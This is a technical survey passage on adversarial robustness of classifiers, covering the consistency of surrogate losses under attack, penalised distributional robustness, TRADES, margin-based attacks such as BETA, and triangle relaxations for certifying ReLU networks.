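Suppose the data consist of two equally common points, $a$ and $b$, each of which has both labels equally often, and the attacker can move either point to the other. A constant classifier is right on one label and wrong on the other whatever the attacker does, so its robust error is 1/2. No classifier can do better, because every classifier has error 1/2 on these data even without an attacker.

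Now give $a$ the score $1/n$ and every other point the score $-1/n$. The attacker presents every positive example as $b$ and every negative example as $a$, so the classifier gets all of them wrong and its robust error is 1. The worst margin of every example is $-1/n$, so the robust hinge risk is $1+1/n$. The lowest possible hinge risk is 1, because $\max(0,1-\alpha)+\max(0,1+\alpha)$ is at least 2 for every $\alpha$. As $n$ grows, the hinge risk approaches its minimum while the robust error stays at twice its minimum.

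The capped hinge, or ρ-margin loss,

$$\phi_\rho(m)=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\,1-m/\rho)\big),$$

does distinguish the two classifiers. With ρ = 1 it equals the hinge for positive margins and stays at 1 for negative ones.

| Scores at $a$ and $b$ | Robust error | Robust hinge risk | Robust ρ-margin risk (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ and $-1/n$ | 1 | $1+1/n$ | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The exact minimisers of the hinge risk cause no problem here. If the scores at $a$ and $b$ are $p$ and $q$, both between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is $1-\min(p,q)$ for a positive example and $1+\max(p,q)$ for a negative one. The average is $1+|p-q|/2$, which is lowest when $p=q$, where the robust error is 1/2. Near-minimisers can do worse, because a small gap between $p$ and $q$ raises the hinge risk only slightly but raises the robust error from 1/2 to 1 if the scores are on opposite sides of zero.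 This can happen even when training is more accurate. With $n=1000$, the hinge risk is already within 0.001 of its minimum.

The example is a smaller version of one in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023), which adapted it from Meunier and colleagues. In Frank and Niles-Weed's version, the data are distributed uniformly over a ball, both labels are equally likely at every point, and the attacker can move any point in the ball to any other.

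### The condition at zero

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this kind of tie is the only obstacle. A non-negative loss φ of the type described above is consistent under attack, for every data distribution, exactly when

$$\inf_\alpha\ \frac{\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)}{2}\ <\ \phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest average loss possible when both labels are equally likely, and the right side is the loss at a score of zero. A score of zero must therefore have a strictly higher average loss than some score that favors one label.

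The hinge loss fails because the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is 1 for every α between −1 and 1 and larger outside that range, so the infimum equals $\phi(0)=1$. Every other convex loss fails too, because a convex function's average at α and −α is never below its value at 0. The ρ-margin loss passes, since α = ρ gives an average of 1/2 while $\phi_\rho(0)=1$.

Being non-convex is not enough. For the sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$, the average of the values at α and −α is always exactly 1/2, which is also the value at zero, so the loss fails. Shifting it to the right by some τ > 0 gives $1/(1+e^{\alpha-\tau})$, which passes. With τ = 1, its value at zero is 0.73, while the average approaches 1/2 as α grows.

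Frank and Niles-Weed use duality to prove that the condition is sufficient. The lowest robust risk equals the highest risk that an attacker can force if he must commit to his changes before seeing the classifier. A sequence of classifiers that minimises the robust risk must also minimise the ordinary risk on the data produced by the best such attack. If the condition holds, every score in some interval around zero has an average loss that exceeds the minimum by at least a fixed amount, whatever the value of η. The share of scores inside that interval on the attacked data must therefore shrink to zero. Because the zero-one loss jumps only at zero, the error rate then converges along with the loss.

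A stronger result holds for the ρ-margin loss, and its proof is shorter. The excess robust error of any classifier is at most its excess robust ρ-margin risk. The ρ-margin loss is never less than the zero-one loss, so a classifier's robust ρ-margin risk is at least its robust error. Frank and Niles-Weed show that the risk and the error have the same optimal value, and subtracting this value from both sides gives the bound. In the two-point example both excesses are 1/2, so the bound would fail if the excess risk were multiplied by any constant smaller than 1.

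Meunier and colleagues had already proved that no convex loss is calibrated under attack, and that the ordinary sigmoid and ramp losses aren't either. They also showed that shifted versions of such losses are calibrated, and suspected that these were consistent as well, which Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed. A loss passes Meunier and colleagues' test for calibration if it is calibrated without an attacker and zero does not minimise $\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)$. For losses that are strictly decreasing around zero, this test is equivalent to the same inequality. So when the classifier is unrestricted, calibration and consistency are equivalent for the usual losses, although the pointwise argument no longer proves it. They are not equivalent for linear classifiers.

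### The dispute over linear classifiers

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) first raised this question in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. They considered linear classifiers through the origin with weight vectors of length 1, inputs of length at most 1, and an attacker who can move each input by up to γ. The attacker can lower each margin by γ, so robust error is the share of examples with a margin of at most γ. When both labels are equally likely, a convex loss has its lowest average at a score of zero, which is within the range of scores that the attacker can reverse, so no convex loss is calibrated for these classifiers.

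Bounded, non-increasing losses can be calibrated. Under a further condition on their shape, they are calibrated exactly when $\phi(\gamma)+\phi(-\gamma)$ exceeds $\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)$ for every α between γ and 1. The sigmoid loss meets this condition with any positive shift. In a two-dimensional illustration with γ = 0.1, the best linear classifier under a shifted ramp loss left 1.2% of examples close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push them across, compared with 10.4% under a shifted hinge loss, though the hinge classifier made fewer errors on unaltered inputs.

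*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) proved that, for linear classifiers of this kind, no continuous loss of the margin is consistent on every distribution, even when the loss is computed at the worst altered input. This disproved the published paper's claim that calibrated losses are also consistent.

One example of the failure uses data spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. All examples in the right half are positive, all those in the lower left quarter are negative, and three in four of those in the upper left quarter are negative. With γ ≈ 0.71, the best weight vector points at 45 degrees and has a robust error of 0.500. The minimisers of the hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses all point at about 8 degrees, and the first three have a robust error of about 0.526. The ramp loss is calibrated and the hinge is not, yet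 the ramp's robust error is very slightly higher. These three losses add only about 0.026 to the best robust error, so the harm is small in this case, and calibration brings little benefit.

Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim and corrected their definition of calibration in a corrigendum that replaces the whole paper. Calibration implies consistency only if some classifier in the permitted class comes close to the best value at all inputs at once. A learner who may use any function can meet this condition in ordinary classification, but one restricted to lines through the origin usually can't, even without an attacker. The corrigendum also shows that convex losses can be calibrated for linear classifiers if η stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2, an assumption known as Massart's noise condition.

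The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues depends on the fixed length of the weight vector. Multiplying the weights by any $k>0$ leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged and multiplies every worst-case margin by $k$. As $k$ increases, the ρ-margin loss falls to 0 for each example with a positive worst-case margin and stays at 1 for the others, so the robust risk approaches the robust error. Since the risk is also never below the error, the two have the same lowest value over all linear classifiers, and any sequence that minimises the risk also minimises the error. The ρ-margin loss is therefore consistent for linear classifiers whose weights can have any length, though a regulariser partly restricts that length.

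The fixed length of the weights also explains another of their experiments. The positive examples lie on a vertical segment 0.109 to the right of the origin, extending upwards, and the negative examples lie on a matching segment 0.109 to the left, extending downwards. With γ = 0.1, a vertical boundary has a robust error of zero. But with weights of length 1, it gives every example a margin of only 0.109, far below the margin of 1 at which the hinge loss becomes zero. Tilting the boundary raises the average margin, so the minimiser of the hinge loss has a robust error of 7.0%, and that of the ramp loss 7.8%. A ρ-margin loss reaches zero robust error if ρ is small enough. The robust hinge loss also does so if the length of the weights is not fixed, because multiplying the vertical boundary's weights by 112 raises every worst-case margin from 0.009 to just above 1.

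Meunier and colleagues separately objected to how Bao and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues treat a score of exactly zero, which both groups count as an error for either label under attack. On a single point that carries both labels equally often, a score of zero minimises any convex loss, and under this convention its error is 1 instead of 1/2. Convex losses would then be inconsistent even with no attacker, which contradicts the standard theory. The objection matters for comparing theorems, but the case against convex losses doesn't depend on how a zero score is counted, because no score is ever zero in the two-point example.

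### When convex losses work

The distributions in these counterexamples are unusual, and Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, identifies what goes wrong in them. An adversarial Bayes classifier is any classifier with the lowest possible robust error. There may be several, and the failure depends on whether they can be mixed. Each classifier can be represented by the set of inputs it labels positive. The adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy" if, for any two optimal sets, every set that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also optimal.

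In the two-point example, labelling everything positive and labelling everything negative are equally good, and no classifier does better. Labelling only $a$ positive lies between these two and is the worst classifier. A convex loss can't rule out such a mixture, because scores near zero minimize it wherever the labels are tied.

Frank proves that, when the data have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent under attack exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. An equivalent condition is that, after the best attack, the two labels are equally likely only on a set of probability zero.

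Suppose the negative and positive classes are equally frequent and normally distributed around 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. For ε < 1, the best robust classifier is a threshold at 1, which is unique up to degeneracy, and convex losses are consistent. The threshold's robust error is 0.31 at ε = 0.5 and 0.5 at ε = 1, where a constant classifier does equally well. For larger ε, only the constant classifiers are best. Uniqueness fails from ε = 1 on and convex losses are inconsistent, but at these values no classifier does better than a constant one. If the classes instead have the same mean and different standard deviations, the best classifier is unique for every ε.

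Convex losses also work whenever some classifier has zero robust error, for example when the two classes lie more than 2ε apart. Meunier and colleagues proved this without assuming that the data distribution has a density. Awasthi and colleagues give a version for restricted classes of classifiers, which also requires that some classifier in the class attain the lowest possible surrogate risk and that the loss be calibrated for the class. Their version covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and unbounded output weights, trained on the robust ρ-margin loss.

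These results make the inconsistency of convex losses seem less alarming than the first theorems suggested. But Frank also cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every ε > 0, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique, so weakening the attacker does not guarantee uniqueness. The method for checking uniqueness works in one dimension, but no general method exists for higher dimensions, so nobody can verify the condition directly for images. The case of more than two classes is also open.

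### How much error a small excess loss allows

Consistency is a statement about a limit. A learner who stops with a small excess loss needs to know how much excess error could remain. One bound requires no theory of consistency. If the attacker can make the classifier err on an example, the worst margin is zero or less and the robust loss is at least $\phi(0)$, so

$$\text{robust error}\ \le\ \frac{\text{robust risk}}{\phi(0)}.$$

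For the logistic loss, $\phi(0)=\ln 2\approx0.69$, so a robust risk of 0.05 guarantees a robust error of at most 7.2% for any classifier and any distribution. The loss gap can therefore be large only when the robust risk stays well above zero, either because the labels are noisy, the perturbation sets of the classes overlap, or the classifier is too simple.

When the lowest possible risk is well above zero, we have to compare excess risks, the amounts by which risks exceed their minimums. Without an attacker, the excess error is at most the excess hinge risk. Smooth losses give weaker guarantees. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) cites a theorem that convex losses with local curvature achieve at best a square-root rate, so guaranteeing an excess error of 0.01 may require an excess surrogate risk on the order of 0.0001.

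A gap between η and 1/2 restores a linear rate. If η is always at least $t$ away from 1/2, the excess error without an attacker is at most the excess risk times

$$\frac{1}{\phi(0)-\min_\alpha C_\phi(\tfrac12-t,\ \alpha)}.$$

For the logistic loss, this factor is about 50 if the rarer label's share can be as high as 40%, and 2.7 if its share never exceeds 10%.

Frank extends these bounds to the attacked case. Losses that satisfy the condition at zero have a linear bound on every distribution. Convex losses have one if η stays bounded away from 1/2 after the best attack. This condition is more demanding than it sounds, because an attacker gains by making the two classes harder to tell apart. For the remaining distributions on which a convex loss is consistent, Frank proves a bound that depends on the distribution. No bound for convex losses can hold on all distributions, because the two-point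 example would violate it. It is unknown whether the new bounds are as tight as possible.

### The price of a consistent loss

Since every convex loss fails the condition at zero, a learner who wants consistency on every distribution has to use a nonconvex loss. This can make training harder, as the two-point example shows. If training starts from the bad classifier, with scores of $1/n$ and $-1/n$, and uses the ρ-margin loss, every worst margin is negative and every loss is 1. Small changes in the scores don't change these losses, so the gradient is zero and training never moves, even though the ρ-margin risk correctly ranks this classifier as worse than a constant one. The hinge has a slope at the same point, which pulls the two scores together but doesn't then push them to the same side of zero.

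The shifted sigmoid with τ = 1 is a compromise. Its slope is never zero, so gradient training from the same start brings both scores towards zero, where a slight asymmetry is enough to send them to the same side, and the risk falls towards 1/2. But the slope is close to zero for examples that the classifier gets badly wrong, so they have almost no influence on training. The slope's magnitude is 0.20 at a margin of zero and 0.0025 at a margin of −5, where the hinge's is still 1.

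For halfspaces, the optimisation gap is unavoidable in general. When the weights are unconstrained, the robust ρ-margin risk and the robust error have the same lowest value, so any efficient algorithm for minimising the risk would also find a halfspace with nearly the lowest robust error. The hardness theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues rules out such an algorithm for worst-case data, under its complexity assumption. The linear program for the robust hinge avoids this obstacle by solving a different problem, but its solution may have a higher robust error.

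This literature has not settled how large the optimisation gap would be for neural networks. Awasthi and colleagues fit only one parameter in their experiments, the angle of a line, so they could reliably find the minimum. They suggest that uncalibrated losses may help explain why the robust accuracy of neural networks is so much lower than their ordinary accuracy. Their data don't test this, and Frank's later result weakens the case. It shows that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted class, a convex loss can mislead a learner only if the best attack leaves the labels tied on a substantial share of inputs. Most robust training of networks still uses cross-entropy, either at the worst input found or, as in TRADES, at the original input with a penalty on how much the output can change.

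## Can the attacker's limit be replaced by a penalty?

Finding the worst input in a perturbation set is NP-hard for a ReLU network, so adversarial training uses whatever input a gradient attack finds, which may not be the worst. An alternative is to replace the fixed limit on the attacker's perturbation with a penalty that grows with its size. If the penalty is large enough and the network is smooth, gradient ascent reliably finds the attacker's best perturbation.

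### A price on movement

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, work this out for neural networks. Let $\ell(x')$ be the loss at $x'$ with the label held fixed, and let the cost of moving from $x$ to $x'$ be half the squared distance, $c(x',x)=\tfrac12\|x'-x\|^2$. At a price of γ per unit of cost, the most the attacker can get from $x$ is

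$$g_\gamma(x)=\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big].$$

It follows that $\ell(x')\le g_\gamma(x)+\gamma\,c(x',x)$ for every $x'$. Averaging over the data, any attack with an average cost of at most ρ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x')]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}[g_\gamma(x)].$$

This is weak duality again, with γ as the multiplier, so every γ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the loss and the cost are continuous, the best γ gives the exact worst case over all data distributions within Wasserstein distance ρ of the original. Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of turning one distribution into another.

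The penalty makes the attacker's problem easy when the loss is smooth with some constant $L$, meaning that its gradient differs between any two inputs by at most $L$ times the distance between them. In one dimension, the second derivative of the loss is at most $L$. Subtracting the penalty lowers the second derivative by γ, to at most $L-\gamma$. If γ exceeds $L$, the attacker's objective curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak.

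For example, take the loss $\ell(x)=1-\cos x$, for which $L=1$, and an input at 0. With $\gamma=1$, the attacker's best choice is to stay at 0, because $1-\cos x$ never exceeds $x^2/2$. So $g_\gamma=0$ and the bound is $\rho$. For a movement of 0.2, the bound is 0.0200 and the true worst loss is 0.0199. For a movement of 2, the bound is 2, well above the true worst loss of 1.416.

Lowering the penalty weight to γ = 0.5 would give a bound of 1.421 at the larger distance, which is almost exact. But the attacker's objective then has a local minimum at 0 and peaks near ±1.9. Gradient ascent that starts from the original input, as Sinha and colleagues' does, never moves because the slope there is zero. It finds $g_\gamma=0$ instead of 0.42, and the supposed bound of 1.0 is below the true worst loss. Shifting the starting point slightly at random would fix this in one dimension, but no such fix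 is guaranteed to work for a network whose loss has many peaks.

The method therefore suits small attacks. At the attacker's best move, the slope of the loss equals γ times the distance moved. If γ is at least $L$ and the slope never exceeds $G$, the attacker moves at most $G/L$. One can still compute the bound for larger moves, but it becomes loose, as in the example.

The budget is also an average. If the average squared movement may be 0.01, the attacker can move every input by 0.1, or move only one input in a hundred, by 1. The bound still limits the average robust loss against an attacker who must keep every input within 0.1, because all such attacks fit the average budget. But the defender cannot tell from a low average which inputs are safe. The inequality for a single $x$ could show that $x$ is safe if the right-hand side stayed below the loss at which the classifier errs, but the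 guarantee Sinha and colleagues prove is for the average.

ReLU networks have no constant $L$, because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and the penalised problem is still NP-hard for them. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the flat half of the ReLU with a curve. Training then works like adversarial training with the penalised attack and takes about the same time, 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. If γ is above $L$, training provably approaches weights where the gradient of the objective is zero, but these need not be the best weights, so an optimisation gap can remain.

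Extending the bound from the training set to new data adds a statistical error term that grows with the size of the model. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may make the bound too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it when they plot their certificate.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained a convolutional network with ELU activations. At their chosen γ, the attacker's problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training examples, so the guarantee was not quite complete. All the networks they compared had at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. Their network resisted small gradient attacks better than networks trained on attacks with a hard limit, but it resisted large ones less well. They acknowledge that for small γ their method is a heuristic like the others.

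### The zero-one loss and linear classifiers

The zero-one loss is not smooth, but the penalised attack on a linear classifier still has a simple solution. In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) penalise the distance an example is moved and limit the average distance to ε. The attacker gains 1 by pushing a correctly classified example across the boundary. If the example lies at distance $d$ from the boundary and the penalty is $t$ per unit of distance, crossing incurs a penalty of $td$, so the attacker benefits only if $td<1$. The penalised loss is therefore $\max(0,1-td)$ for a correctly classified example and 1 for one that is already misclassified.

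For a linear classifier, $d$ is the margin divided by the dual norm of $w$. The length of $w$ does not affect any decision, so the learner can set that norm equal to $t$. Minimising the worst-case error over all linear classifiers then becomes

$$\min_{w,b}\ \varepsilon\|w\|_*+\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(1,\max(0,\,1-y(w\cdot x+b))\big)\Big].$$

The expression inside the expectation is the capped hinge, which is consistent under attack when the learner may use any function. Xu and colleagues had derived the ordinary SVM from a robust hinge loss with one budget shared across the whole training set. Here, a similar shared budget with the zero-one loss leads to a capped SVM. The reformulation is exact, so there is no bound gap or loss gap for this attacker.

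An attacker with an average budget differs from one with a limit per input. Suppose ten examples are all correctly classified, two of them at distances 0.2 and 0.3 from the boundary and the others more than 1 away. An average budget of 0.05 gives a total of 0.5, which is just enough to push the two nearest examples across and raise the error to 20%. An attacker who can move each example by at most 0.05 can't push any of them across, so the error stays at zero.

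If the shared budget ε is small enough, the best classifier against it makes the fewest errors and, among classifiers that do so, has the largest distance $m^*$ between the boundary and the nearest correctly classified example. With a limit per input below $m^*$, by contrast, any classifier that separates the data and keeps its boundary farther from every example than the limit has zero robust error, so that objective does not favour a wider gap. For $n$ equally weighted, separable examples, the theorem of Ho-Nguyen and Wright requires ε below $m^*/n$, which is very small for a large training set and too little to move even one example fully across the boundary. For larger budgets, the best classifier maximises the average distance of the examples nearest the boundary, where the share of examples in this average equals the optimal worst-case error.

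The capped hinge is not convex, so an optimisation gap can remain. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that no gap remains in the limit of unlimited data if the inputs are distributed symmetrically around the origin, a hyperplane through the origin determines every label, and the regulariser is the squared length of $w$. The objective then has only one stationary point, a $w$ with the right direction. They also minimised a smoothed version of the objective from 20 random starts on each of ten simulated data sets. For normally distributed inputs, all 20 runs reached the same solution once the data set had about 800 examples in 5 dimensions, or 6,400 in 40. These results don't conflict with the hardness theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues, whose proof depends on labels that no halfspace fits.

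They also changed the labels of 5% to 15% of the training examples and moved those examples further from the boundary. The capped hinge had a much lower test error than the ordinary hinge. Because the test inputs were clean, this result shows resistance to corrupted training data. The distances from the test inputs to the boundary are more relevant to decision-time attacks. Clean test inputs, especially those nearest the boundary, were on average at least as far from the capped hinge's boundary as from the ordinary hinge's, and the difference grew as more labels were changed.

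### TRADES: a penalty on changes in the output

TRADES keeps the hard limit on the attacker's movement and puts a penalty in the learner's objective. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the identity

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but the attacker can push across the decision boundary. Lowering one can raise the other. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a line segment and the true label alternates between successive intervals of length ε. The classifier that follows the labels has a natural error of 0 but a boundary error of 1. A constant classifier has a natural error of 1/2 and a boundary error of 0, so it is more robust.

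For two classes with labels ±1 and a calibrated loss φ with $\phi(0)\ge1$, Zhang and colleagues prove that for any λ > 0

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*\big)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)}\phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

Here $R_\phi$ is the ordinary surrogate risk, and stars mark the lowest possible values. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess surrogate risk into excess natural error, and for the hinge loss it is the identity. The last term bounds the boundary error because, if the attacker can cross the boundary, some $x'$ has a score that is zero or opposite in sign to $f(x)$. The product $f(x)f(x')$ is then at most zero, so φ is at least 1.

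The bound is tight only in the sense that no smaller bound of this form holds for all distributions and classifiers. For any value of the left side between 0 and 1, some distribution, classifier and λ make the two sides almost equal. The bound may still be loose for a particular network. Zhang and colleagues used a gradient attack to estimate both sides on MNIST images of ones and threes with ε = 0.1. The two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

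The left side compares the classifier with the best natural error, which may be unattainable under attack. With the alternating labels, the left side is at least 1/2 for every classifier, so the learner cannot always make the bound small.

For networks with several classes, TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{x'\in U(x)}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big],$$

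where $\mathcal L$ is a loss such as cross-entropy. A larger weight 1/λ makes the classifier keep its output steadier around each example, even at the cost of natural accuracy. The second term doesn't use the label, so it can also be trained on unlabelled data.

Unlike the theorem's objective, this one drops $\psi^{-1}$ and moves λ outside the loss. Implementations also commonly measure the change in output by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities agree. Outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) predict different classes, so the theorem needs a penalty of at least 1, but their divergence is only 0.0008. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) notes that the divergence term makes the objective uncalibrated.

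The earlier example, in which two points each carry both labels equally often, supports this. With scores of $1/n$ and $-1/n$, the logistic loss plus the divergence approaches its minimum, ln 2, as $n$ grows, while the robust error stays at 1. But with the theorem's own penalty, the hinge loss and λ = 1, the objective is about 2 for this classifier and 1 for a constant score of 1, so it ranks them correctly.

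Even the theorem's version of the penalty would lose its guarantee in practice, because the bound needs the true maximum over $U(x)$. Zhang and colleagues search for this maximum with projected gradient steps, starting from a slightly perturbed copy of $x$ because the gradient at $x$ is zero. As in adversarial training, the search gives only a lower bound on the maximum, so the computed penalty can be small even when the boundary error is large.

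TRADES worked well as a heuristic. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 for an 18-layer network (ResNet-18), with ε = 0.031, accuracy under a gradient attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and natural accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with 1/λ = 6 reached 56.6% under a 20-step attack and 56.4% under a 1,000-step attack. The network of Madry and colleagues reached 47.0% under the 20-step attack.

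### Which objective should the attacker have?

In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker maximises the same surrogate loss that the learner minimises. This is harmless with two classes, because the loss depends on a single margin and the input with the highest loss also has the lowest margin. Robey and colleagues point out that with more classes, the input with the highest cross-entropy may be correctly classified even when the attacker could have caused an error.

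With ten classes, for instance, if the true class has probability 0.11 and the other nine share the rest equally, the classifier is right but the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. If the true class has probability 0.49 and one rival has 0.51, the classifier is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who can choose between these outputs to maximize cross-entropy picks the first, even though it causes no error.

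Robey and colleagues also give a linear classifier for which this happens. Its three scores are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, the input is $(0,-1)$ with true class 1, and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The cross-entropy is largest at $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the decision is still correct. Moving diagonally to about $(0.57,-0.43)$ gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the input is misclassified as class 3, yet the loss is only 0.92, compared with 0.97 at $(0,-0.2)$. Moving straight up raises the loss more because it shrinks class 1's lead over both other classes, but the attacker only needs one of them to score higher than class 1.

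Their remedy is to give the attacker the negative margin, the score of a rival class minus that of the true class. He solves

$$\max_{j\neq y}\ \max_{x'\in U(x)}\ \big[f_j(x')-f_y(x')\big].$$

If the result is positive, the attacker has found a misclassification, and if it is negative, none exists. The learner still minimises cross-entropy at the input the attacker returns. The attacker and learner now have different objectives, so the game is non-zero-sum.

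Robey and colleagues go further and claim that training on the maximum of a surrogate gives no guarantee of robustness, which is too strong if the maximum is exact. The earlier bound for the logistic loss, that the robust error is at most the robust risk divided by ln 2, also holds for cross-entropy with several classes, because the true class has a probability of at most 1/2 wherever the classifier errs. Cross-entropy at the input with the worst margin gives an upper bound in the same way, and this bound is never larger than the first, so the new objective improves a bound that the old one already had. Both bounds fail if the attack misses the maximum.

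The attack, BETA, runs a separate gradient ascent for each rival class and keeps the result with the largest negative margin. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against it, with ε = 8/255, and compared the result with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, a variant that treats misclassified examples differently. The table gives the lowest accuracy under the five attacks they tried, because robust accuracy can be no higher than that. "Best" is the network chosen on held-out data during training, and "last" is the one at the end.

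| Training (attack steps) | Natural accuracy, best | Lowest robust accuracy, best | Lowest robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (10) | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES (10) | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART (10) | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA (10) | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA (20) | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The networks chosen during training differ little in robustness, but by the end of training the three older methods have lost 2 to 4 points and BETA almost none. This late decline on test data is known as robust overfitting, and Robey and colleagues attribute it to the wrong surrogate. Their comparison does not establish the cause, because BETA also runs nine attacks per example on ten classes, which takes much more computing time. Either the extra attacks or the new objective could have helped. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that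 includes this work, repeats the argument against the shared objective and describes BETA's robustness on CIFAR-10 as competitive.

The case for attacking margins is stronger when testing finished networks. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and ran about five times as fast. But BETA never found more errors than AutoAttack, and an older attack that also targets one rival class at a time did at least as well as BETA on all nine networks with the same number of steps.

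## How can the worst attack on a neural network be bounded?

When one attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran 200-step gradient attacks from ten random starts on an image of a handwritten "eight". The attacks found no misclassified image within ε = 0.1 of the original, but an exhaustive search found one that the network labelled "two". Ruling out every such image requires a lower bound on each margin that holds over the whole perturbation set.

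A ReLU network alternates affine layers, which compute weighted sums and add constants, with layers of ReLU units. If the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, linear inequalities describe the possible inputs exactly, and each affine layer adds only linear equations. So only the ReLU units need relaxing, and usually not all of them.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a unit's input $s$ lies between known limits $l$ and $u$. If $l\ge0$, the unit is always active and its output $a$ equals $s$. If $u\le0$, the output is always zero. Both cases are linear. If $l<0<u$, the unit is called unstable, and the possible pairs $(s,a)$ form a bent line from $(l,0)$ through $(0,0)$ to $(u,u)$. The smallest convex set that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners:

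$$a\ge0,\qquad a\ge s,\qquad a\le\frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l}.$$

The error is largest at $s=0$, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to $-ul/(u-l)$. This maximum is 1 for limits of ±2 and 2 for limits of ±4, so looser limits on a unit's input also make its relaxation looser.

A network with two hidden units shows what the relaxation can lose. Let its margin be

$$m(x)=2.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

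with the nominal input at $(0,0)$, and let the attacker choose any point in $[-1,1]^2$. If both units are active, their outputs add up to $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is active, its output is at most $|x_1|+|x_2|$, which is also at most 2. The worst margin is therefore 0.5, and no attack succeeds.

Both units have inputs between −2 and 2, so the third inequality limits each output to $(s+2)/2$. These limits sum to $x_1+2$, which reaches 3 at $x_1=1$. The relaxed worst margin is therefore −0.5, so the relaxation fails to prove that the classifier is robust at this input. At $(1,0)$, for example, each unit outputs 1, but its triangle allows 1.5. The triangle is the smallest convex set for a single unit, so a tighter bound has to constrain several units together, as semidefinite and multi-neuron relaxations do.

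### A linear program and its dual

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) made the triangle relaxation usable for training. For each rival class, a linear program minimises the margin subject to the limits on the input, the equations of the affine layers and the inequalities for the ReLU units. If the minimum is positive for every rival, no attack within the limits works.

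The program has a variable for every unit in the network, and the learner would have to solve it for each example and each rival class at every step of training. Wong and Kolter avoid this through weak duality, which guarantees that any feasible point of the dual problem gives a lower bound on the margin. They show that a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, called the dual network, produces such a point.

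Let $c$ be the vector that picks a margin out of the class scores, with 1 for the true class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. The backward pass computes a number ν for each unit's input and $\hat\nu$ for each unit's output. These numbers measure how fast the bound on the margin falls as that input or output rises. The pass starts with $\nu=-c$ at the scores. Going back through an affine layer with weights $W$ gives $\hat\nu=W^{\top}\nu$, and going back through a ReLU unit gives

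$$\nu=\begin{cases}0&\text{if the unit is always inactive,}\\ \hat\nu&\text{if it is always active,}\\ \dfrac{u}{u-l}\,\hat\nu&\text{if it is unstable and }\hat\nu\ge0,\\ \alpha\,\hat\nu&\text{if it is unstable and }\hat\nu<0,\end{cases}$$

where α can be any number between 0 and 1. If $\hat\nu$ is positive, a high output hurts the margin, so the attacker wants it high and the top edge of the triangle limits him. If $\hat\nu$ is negative, he wants the output low, and a line through the origin with slope α limits him instead.

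The bound on the margin is then

$$J=-\sum\nu\cdot b\;-\;\hat\nu_{\text{in}}\cdot x\;-\;\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_{\text{in}}\|_1\;+\sum_{\text{unstable}}l\,\max(0,\nu).$$

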